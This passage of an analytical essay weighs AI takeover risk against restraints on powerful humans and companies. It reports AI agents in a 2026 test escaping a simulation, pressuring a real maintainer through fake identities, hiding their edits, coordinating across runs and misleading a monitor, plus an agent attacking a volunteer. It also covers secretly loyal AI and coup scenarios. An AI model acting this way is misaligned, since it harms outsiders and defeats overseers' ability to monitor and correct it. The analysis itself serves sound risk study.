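| 9 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |

The 0.1% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for any government, let alone for an AI system. But the exact figure doesn't change the pattern: a tenth actor that is no worse than the other nine still raises the total risk, and ninety-one more raise it about tenfold.

The calculation makes several assumptions that may not hold, including that every actor can cause a catastrophe. A chatbot that answers questions about phone contracts has no access to anything dangerous, so adding a hundred of them would leave the total at 0.9%. The calculation should count only systems that have dangerous access or the capability to get it.

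Independence is doubtful too, because copies of one model share its faults. If a hundred copies all go wrong in exactly the same circumstances, the yearly chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 0.1%, the same as for a single copy, but when it happens, all hundred go wrong together. For a hundred actors that each have a 0.1% chance, the total can be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, depending on how their failures are correlated. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range.

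Each actor's chance may also change as others arrive, because rivals can provoke one another, as in an arms race, or watch and deter one another.

Finally, the calculation assumes that new actors join the old ones, but AI would often replace a human decision-maker instead. A government that lets software judge whether a missile warning is real still counts as one actor, so there are still nine. The risk then depends on whether the software makes mistakes more or less often than officers did. Halving every government's chance of a catastrophe would lower the total to about 0.45%, and doubling it would raise the total to about 1.8%.

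AI could also restrain the other actors, for example by finding weaknesses in a power company's software before an attacker does. To keep the total at 0.9% with a hundred actors, these defences would have to cut each actor's chance to about 0.009%, an eleventh of what it was. People who expect AI to make the world safer in this way are relying on a large improvement, though not an impossible one.

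How quickly a dangerous capability spreads depends on how hard it is to get what it requires. Eight countries are known to have tested nuclear weapons, and their first tests came about nine years apart on average. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both hard to make. Kristensen and Korda think that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and might have material for at least 90. Attack software needs nothing that scarce, although the best AI models do need expensive chips. A hundred capable actors is therefore more realistic for harm done through computers than for nuclear weapons, and many of those actors could be individuals.

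### Does the argument prove too much about companies?

Katja Grace, who helped set out AI Impacts' argument about the pace of change, also lists many objections to the usual case for existential risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The simplest version of that case is that very capable AI systems will probably have goals, that those goals will probably be bad for people, and that systems with bad goals could take control of the future. Grace rewrites this with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Companies also pursue goals, making as much money as possible is not the same as doing what is good for people, and a large company can do things that no individual can. The same reasoning therefore implies that companies are about to take over the world.

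Grace thinks the rewritten argument describes real problems with companies, but she points out that hardly anyone expects companies to destroy humanity. One could answer that companies are made of people, who can restrain them to some extent, or that companies aren't clever or coherent enough to do so. She responds that the argument about AI then has to include those differences, because without them it applies to companies too.

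That is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. It is a demand for a missing premise, and the argument about speed and power may already contain one. If we put companies into the argument's four steps, "companies control critical infrastructure" and "companies can do great harm" are plainly true, but "companies think faster than people" is the false step.

The history is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a company has taken over a large territory before. The East India Company, a trading firm with shareholders in London, ruled much of India for about a century, and in the early 1800s it had an army of some 260,000 men. The British government took over its territories only after the rebellion of 1857. The company's rule fell far short of destroying humanity, the subject of Grace's argument.

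In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people at almost everything, including scientific discovery, good judgement and social skills. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or living tissue. He argued that companies and the scientific community don't qualify because they aren't intellects and do many things much worse than a single person does. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

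The example is good, and it is mostly about speed. A spokesperson can talk to you in real time, but only with what one person knows. An answer that draws on everyone has to wait for meetings, e-mails and journals. But Bostrom is only defining the word "superintelligence". Something can be dangerous without meeting his definition. The models of late 2026 don't meet it, since they fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on every task it set them. It is more useful to ask how companies and AI systems differ in practice.

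*Are companies fast?* Hiring more people lets a company do more work at once but does little to speed up its work on any one question. If five managers must approve a proposal in turn, and each leaves it in an inbox for a day before reading it for ten minutes, the company takes a working week to do 50 minutes of thinking. Companies do act quickly through software, as Knight Capital did when its trading system made disastrous trades for 45 minutes, but that speed comes from the software.

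An institution's employees have aims of their own, and they argue, form factions, leak documents and resign. Copies of one AI model are more alike than any two employees, and the agents in OpenAI's tests cooperated across runs that were supposed to be separate. But being alike doesn't give copies a common purpose, because each works from its own instructions.

Grace also doubts that AI systems will pursue any goal very consistently. She imagines a range of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, from an ordinary thermostat to a machine that renovates the house, funds research and builds a mining empire to control the temperature. A useful system could be close to the thermostat's end of the range. For instance, it could tidy a house through a huge number of simple reflexes, without ever looking for new ways to achieve its goal. If most AI systems are like that, they will be less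 unified than a well-run company.

The clearest difference between AI systems and powerful people or institutions is that AI systems can be copied. Someone can copy a 500-gigabyte model in under seven minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and the copy can do everything the original can. A company that wants a second engineer with twenty years' experience has to find one or wait twenty years for someone to gain that experience. Each copy of a model needs chips to run on, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can work at once.

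Grace's comparison is therefore strongest as a warning against arguments that rely only on goals and power. It also becomes weaker as companies automate, because a company that hands most of its work to AI agents keeps its money, legal rights and data centres, and gains workers that are fast and easy to copy.

### Where does power come from?

Grace also disputes the common argument that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so anything more intelligent than humans will dominate humans. She thinks this gets the source of human power wrong. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an American of average intelligence today. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because his society has saved up people's discoveries for thousands of years and lets him trade and communicate with strangers.

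By this account, an AI system as clever as one person would on its own achieve about as much as Alice. Grace's main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, worked on it. So nobody should expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. She writes that this expectation is off "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

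The example works well against a single clever machine but much less well against a large number of them. If the project took three years, it used about 300,000 years of human work. One AI system working 100 times faster than a person would need 3,000 years to do as much. A million copies would need about a day, if the work were all thinking and the copies could divide it perfectly. Neither condition is realistic. Most of the project's workers were building and running enormous uranium and plutonium plants, and faster thinking doesn't shorten physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. But Amodei's country of geniuses is a society in the sense that matters to Grace, and she accepts that many AI systems together might achieve what a society can.

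She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, two of Bob's main advantages over Alice. The rest of Bob's power depends on how other people treat him. He can earn wages, own property, vote and sign contracts. An AI system generally can't, and any money it earns goes to its owner. Grace notes that even among humans, intelligence without such advantages doesn't seem to bring much power, and observes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

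Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. This is one reason they distinguish capability from power. They expect AI's capability to keep growing but think people can limit its power.

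Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations already give a system important decisions only after it has handled less important ones reliably. Suppose somebody asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it takes the order literally, ignores traffic laws and steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned, so it would never get to run a factory. A system might instead behave well until it had enough power and only then pursue other aims. They regard this as an engineering problem that developers already test for and that AI can help to detect.

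This is a good account of the power people give to a machine, but it doesn't cover power that a machine takes without permission. Volt Typhoon used stolen passwords to get into American water companies, and an AI system with the same skills could do the same. The agents at OpenAI got past network restrictions without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that better security would stop misaligned systems as well as criminals, but Volt Typhoon kept its access to some utilities for five years, which shows how much their security needed to improve.

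Grace's point about society applies even to hackers, though. The government behind Volt Typhoon could pay the group's members, train them and protect them from arrest. An AI system acting for itself would be at a real disadvantage, because it would have to find its own money and computing power and keep its owner from noticing. This would matter less if a government or a criminal gang backed the system, but that would be another case of powerful humans using AI.

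### Can people with AI tools keep up with AI agents?

Comparisons between AI and people usually ignore the tools people have. Grace calls human-level capability "a moving target", because people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who could use an image generator. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human teams are already close to the limit of what is possible in both cases, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable.

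If they are right, an AI agent that tried to seize control would face opponents with most of its abilities as well as the money, the legal rights and the weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often favours the defender in computer security, because defenders can find and repair faults in their own systems first. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools that test open-source software for errors. But such defences protect only those who use them, and a small water company may have older tools than its attackers.

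One reader objected under Grace's post that if AI is better than a human, two AI systems working together should beat a human working with one, making the human a "third wheel". This is already true in chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can hardly do better than play whatever the machine suggests. It isn't yet generally true of research, because the models that Epoch AI tested preferred their own work to better work by people, and a person who can tell which draft is better still adds something.

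Grace herself lists three advantages that an agent might have over a person with a tool. First, developers may be unable to build certain abilities without also producing an agent, in which case there would be no equivalent tool. Second, an agent takes the final goal into account at every step, whereas a tool does its part of the job without any information about that goal. Third, an agent can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a device. For example, someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it all day, while someone with a calculator will take it out only when the calculation seems worth the trouble.

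Grace expected that last advantage to matter mostly for small, quick tasks, with people using tools still doing large, important ones such as advanced science. That prediction is now partly out of date, because in 2026 dozens of agents wrote the first computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But one researcher directed them, and the agents gained no money, rights or authority from their success. A person with a team of agents doesn't fit neatly on either side of her comparison, and a lot of important work may be done this way.

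The delay in using an AI tool matters more when decisions are frequent. Suppose a person needs ten seconds to read and approve each action the tool recommends. If the job requires one decision an hour, approval adds less than 0.3% to the time it takes, so an agent that acts without approval would be barely faster. If the job requires a decision every second, the person can approve only one in ten, however good the tool is.

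Grace concedes that even in a world where people with tools mostly keep up, agents would still have a substantial edge in dealing rapidly with people and in "responding to rapidly evolving strategic situations". Those situations include cyberattacks, market crashes and some kinds of fighting, which are the main concern of the argument about speed and power. On 6 May 2010, traders had some of the best tools in the world, but it took an automatic rule that people had written beforehand to stop the E-Mini's final plunge.

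## Would what restrains powerful people also restrain AI systems?

Most powerful people never do the worst they could. Some don't want to, and many of the rest are held back by restraints, meaning anything that stops an actor from using its power. Comparing AI systems to powerful humans is reassuring only if similar restraints work on both.

Several restraints stopped South Korea's president in a single night. On 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, so 190 members got into the chamber, some by climbing the fence, and voted to cancel the order about two and a half hours after he announced it. Yoon complied before dawn. Four months later, the Constitutional Court removed him from office.

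### Five restraints

The restraints that work on an AI system depend on its situation. In the table, an *independent* system is a misaligned one running on computers that its owners can't reach. A *dependent* system, whatever its aims, still needs its owners for chips, electricity and permission. The middle column describes a person who commands obedient AI systems. The ratings are rough judgements.

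| What restrains powerful people | Independent AI system | Person with obedient AI | Dependent AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| They need many others to obey | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Others can punish or deter them | Uncertain | Strong until they win | Moderate |
| They have rivals | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| They would suffer from the disaster | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| They act slowly enough for others to oppose them | Weak | Weak | Depends on its authority |

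Yoon needed soldiers to clear the parliament, and soldiers can refuse, stall or talk to reporters. An independent AI system could give much of its work to copies of itself, and a person could give much of theirs to obedient AI systems. Both would still need people or robots for physical work. A dependent AI system also needs someone to keep paying for its electricity.

An AI system might also find people willing to help it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, thinks that a system working against human control could "recruit human allies" and play people with conflicting goals off against one another. The soldiers in Seoul knew who had sent them, but if a government tried to shut such a system down, Christiano thinks an ordinary person might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company (Gibbs,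 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Punishment works on people because they care about their freedom and their lives. Grace notes that even particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably, because it isn't in their interests to do otherwise. She expects incentives to still control some aims in more capable beings, such as advanced AI systems, but a narrower range of them. If an AI system depends on its owners, they can switch it off, retrain it or delete it. If it has an aim that it can't pursue while switched off, that threat gives it a reason to behave, but also a reason to hide what it is doing or disable the switch. Threatening one copy of a system may achieve little if the other copies carry on.

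Rivals restrain an actor only if they are roughly as capable as it is. An independent AI system would face governments, security companies and other AI systems, many of them with more money and chips. A person with sole use of the best AI systems would have fewer serious rivals.

A leader who starts a nuclear war will probably lose their country and perhaps their life. A deadly virus wouldn't infect an AI system or damage its data centre. But if the virus left nobody to run the power stations, the system would soon lose its electricity, since a data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for only a day or two. A misaligned system that plans ahead therefore has a reason to keep people alive and working until machines can replace them. This wouldn't stop a system from causing a disaster by mistake, because the system wouldn't see the disaster coming.

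The vote in Seoul came in time partly because soldiers take hours to seal off and clear a large building. When the harm happens within minutes, as in the trading accidents of 2010 and 2012, there is no time for a vote. But AI systems are fast at only some of the tasks that seizing power requires. One might break into a ministry's computers in an afternoon, but building a drone factory takes months, and somebody is likely to notice.

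### Coups without soldiers

AI weakens the restraints on powerful people mainly by reducing their need for others to obey them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to hold buildings and officials to run the country afterwards. If AI systems can do those jobs, the leaders need far fewer people to cooperate.

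Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three developments that would make this easier:

- A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law.
- Somebody at an AI company could train its systems to have a secret loyalty that doesn't show up in tests. If those systems then helped to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on.
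- A few people could have sole use of the best systems, and with them an enormous advantage in planning, hacking and weapons design.

A few battalions have been enough in past coups when the other units stayed out of it, so someone could seize power without automating a whole army. Because armies still rely on people for most physical work, AI could probably replace officials, analysts and censors more easily than infantry.

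In a coup of this kind, the AI systems follow orders and the danger comes from humans. Such a coup is a difficult case for the reply that powerful people already have the same capabilities. Yoon had the weapons and the legal command of the army. If he had sent machines that obeyed only him, the 190 members might never have reached the chamber. The machines would have given him more power even with equally destructive weapons, because he would not have depended on soldiers who could hold back.

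The proposed remedies aim to restore the check that people provide when they refuse orders. Developers could train military and government AI systems to reject illegal orders, outside auditors could look for secret loyalties, and governments could make sure that no single person commands enough AI systems to take over. But owners don't fully control a system that can refuse their orders, and if it is poor at judging what is legal, this safeguard against dictators can cause accidents.

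A coup leader who relied on AI instead of soldiers and officials would also make misaligned systems more dangerous, because the people who might have disobeyed the leader might also have noticed the systems doing something nobody had asked for.

### What AI systems still need from people

The opposing argument starts with how little AI systems own. They run on chips that somebody else bought, in buildings that use enough electricity to be noticed. Ten thousand H100 chips at 700 watts each draw seven megawatts, about as much as 6,000 American homes, not counting cooling.

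AI systems also have no money, and Grace doubts that anyone will pay them, since they don't need wages to do the work they were trained for. An AI system could do brilliant work for years without becoming more powerful. She allows that a system could use its work to further its own aims slightly, for example by slipping material that serves them into an advertisement while still giving the customer what they ordered.

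AI systems are also at a disadvantage if people distrust them. Grace points out that a slightly misaligned system is worth less to its owner because it does the job less well, and that even a perfectly aligned one is a risk if nobody can verify its aims. She expects employers to prefer people with simpler tools where trust matters and AI is only a little better. She imagines a future in which people everywhere are suspicious of AI systems, but the systems are very persuasive, so there is a constant risk that they will move people to give them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

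People's behaviour since she wrote in 2022 suggests that they often choose convenience despite their distrust, as when users let agents change their files without asking permission. An electricity company has more reason to be careful than these users. But an AI system can use any access that people grant it for convenience, even if it owns nothing.

Other AI systems could also monitor an agent, but a monitor running the same model as the agent may be misled by the same bad reasons.

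### Deterrence between states

Governments may be able to restrain one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading AI powers are already close to a standoff like that between nuclear powers, in which each holds back for fear of how the others would respond. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

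Suppose one country is about to build a superintelligence. It may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and the system may endanger everyone if it doesn't. Both outcomes are bad for the rivals, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. They could hack into it and quietly spoil the training or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing ahead. To keep this deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate, let others see what happens in their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities.

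Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds. A submarine can fire back days after an attack, so the threat works even if the attack was a surprise. A saboteur has to notice the AI project in time and judge correctly how far it has got. Seismographs can pick up a nuclear test from across the world, but a better training method leaves no such trace. If AI made AI research ten times faster, a year's warning would shrink to about five weeks. A government could start a war over an ordinary data centre if it misjudged the signs, or act too late if it waited for certainty.

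The threat is also aimed at the people who decide whether to build a system. It might stop a president from approving a reckless project, but it would do much less to stop a misaligned system that had already copied itself elsewhere. Terrorists have no data centres worth bombing, so for them Hendrycks and colleagues suggest controls like those on uranium. Governments would track advanced chips, perhaps by having the chips report their own location, and companies would protect their models' parameters from theft.

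### What speed and power add

Speed and power don't give a system bad aims. What they do can be seen by treating risk as a product:

risk = chance of a harmful aim or error × harm the system could do × chance that restraint fails

In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. On each job, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going seriously wrong, through either a bad aim or a mistake. It can use a $1 million account, and staff fail to stop 10% of wrong payments. The company then gives the agent access to a $100 million account. Later, the company speeds up the payments, so staff have less time to react and miss half of the wrong ones.

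| | Chance of going wrong | Possible harm | Chance that restraint fails | Expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agent, small account | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | 10% | $100 |
| Slow agent, large account | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 10% | $10,000 |
| Fast agent, large account | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 50% | $50,000 |

The expected loss is now 500 times as high, although the agent is as likely to go wrong as before. To bring the expected loss back to $100 without reducing the agent's speed or access, the developer would have to cut the chance of going wrong to 1 in 500,000. If that chance were zero, the expected loss in every row would be zero.

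Good aims aren't enough to keep an AI system from doing harm, because it can also make mistakes. Knight Capital's trading system had no real aims, yet its errors lost the firm more than $460 million.

Real systems are more complicated than the formula because speed and power can also make harm more likely. A faster agent does more jobs, so it has more opportunities to go wrong in a year even if the chance on each job stays the same. Criminals have more reason to hijack an agent with access to $100 million. And a misaligned system that behaves well while it is weak may stop doing so once it is powerful enough to achieve its aims. Its behaviour would then get worse as its power grew, even though its aims hadn't changed.

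### The test of July 2026

It is hard to measure how likely AI systems are to go wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from a July 2026 test in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

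In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone.

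Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or forbidden it to. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The challenge was very hard, and mistakes in the instructions for some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Ordinary customers don't use the model under these conditions, so one in five is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave for them. The agent was trying to finish its assigned task, not seeking power for its own sake, but it used means that its users would never have approved.

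The restraints held, though AISI says that in several cases they held only narrowly. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. For about three days, the main obstacle was the caution of strangers who didn't know they were part of a test. Security staff noticed odd network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI later tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Six of the eight tried at least occasionally to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in more than half its runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so rarely or never.

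That looks like progress, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have better aims or are better at recognising tests. By contrast, attacks became more common with each new OpenAI model. The newest, GPT-6 Astra, usually reasoned that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

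The models also held back for different reasons. Newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside their task, while Mythos 5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. A system that stops only when it meets practical obstacles will do more harm as people give it more access, even if its aims stay the same. A low rate of bad behaviour in a locked-down test is therefore weak evidence about such a system's aims.

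The researchers added information to the agent's notes making clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then replayed the original attack. When questioned separately, Mythos 5 usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it returned to the task.

The incident also weakens the hope that AI systems will keep one another in check. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's automatic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's written reasoning contained false justifications for it.

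Agents have also acted against people outside tests. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic (2026) reports that a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to try to force a change of mind. Here too, the agent targeted a person who had the authority to refuse it, and its only means of pressure was a web page.

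### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Christiano warned at the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) quotes his definition in *Driverless*. In a takeover, AI systems with their own goals would be in charge of Earth as humans are now, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover.

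His opinion carries weight because he helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on human feedback. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In terms of the formula, he thinks that the chance of a harmful aim is high and that ordinary training may be raising it.

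Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He put the chance within three years at close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps to prevent it, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). In an interview published by Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI systems powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

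Dividing 10% by one third gives 30%. So if systems that powerful existed, Christiano's figures imply roughly a 30% chance that they would have harmful aims and that every restraint on them would fail within the year. This is only a rough guide, because he gave the figures on different occasions and perhaps with different assumptions. But it shows that his one-year doubt is mostly about whether such powerful systems will exist so soon. A critic who trusts the restraints would have to argue that 30% is too high.

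Grace made points that support that argument four years before the lectures. She writes that taking over the world would help with almost any goal if it took no effort or resources, but that it is "super duper duper expensive and hard" and not worth considering for nearly any human goal. It might be easier for AI systems than for people, but how much easier is an empirical question that the usual argument leaves open. Many AI systems may also have only short-term goals. A chess player who wants to win the current game has no reason to spend the next ten years acquiring wealth. And if only a small part of AI work went towards seizing power, people might have decades of practice at stopping small attempts before a large one.

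The agents in AISI's test partly fit her picture, since they were trying to solve a puzzle and showed no sign of trying to govern anyone. They also partly fit Christiano's, because a short-term goal was enough to make them deceive strangers. Grace's argument about decades of practice also assumes that AI capabilities grow slowly, which is harder to believe now than it was in 2022.

Grace and Christiano disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Grace considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern and only rejected the idea that disaster was overwhelmingly likely. Christiano's three-year figure implies about an even chance of avoiding a takeover even if companies do nothing, and he wants them to take substantial action. He told Patel that they should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China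 could steal a superintelligence during development, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.
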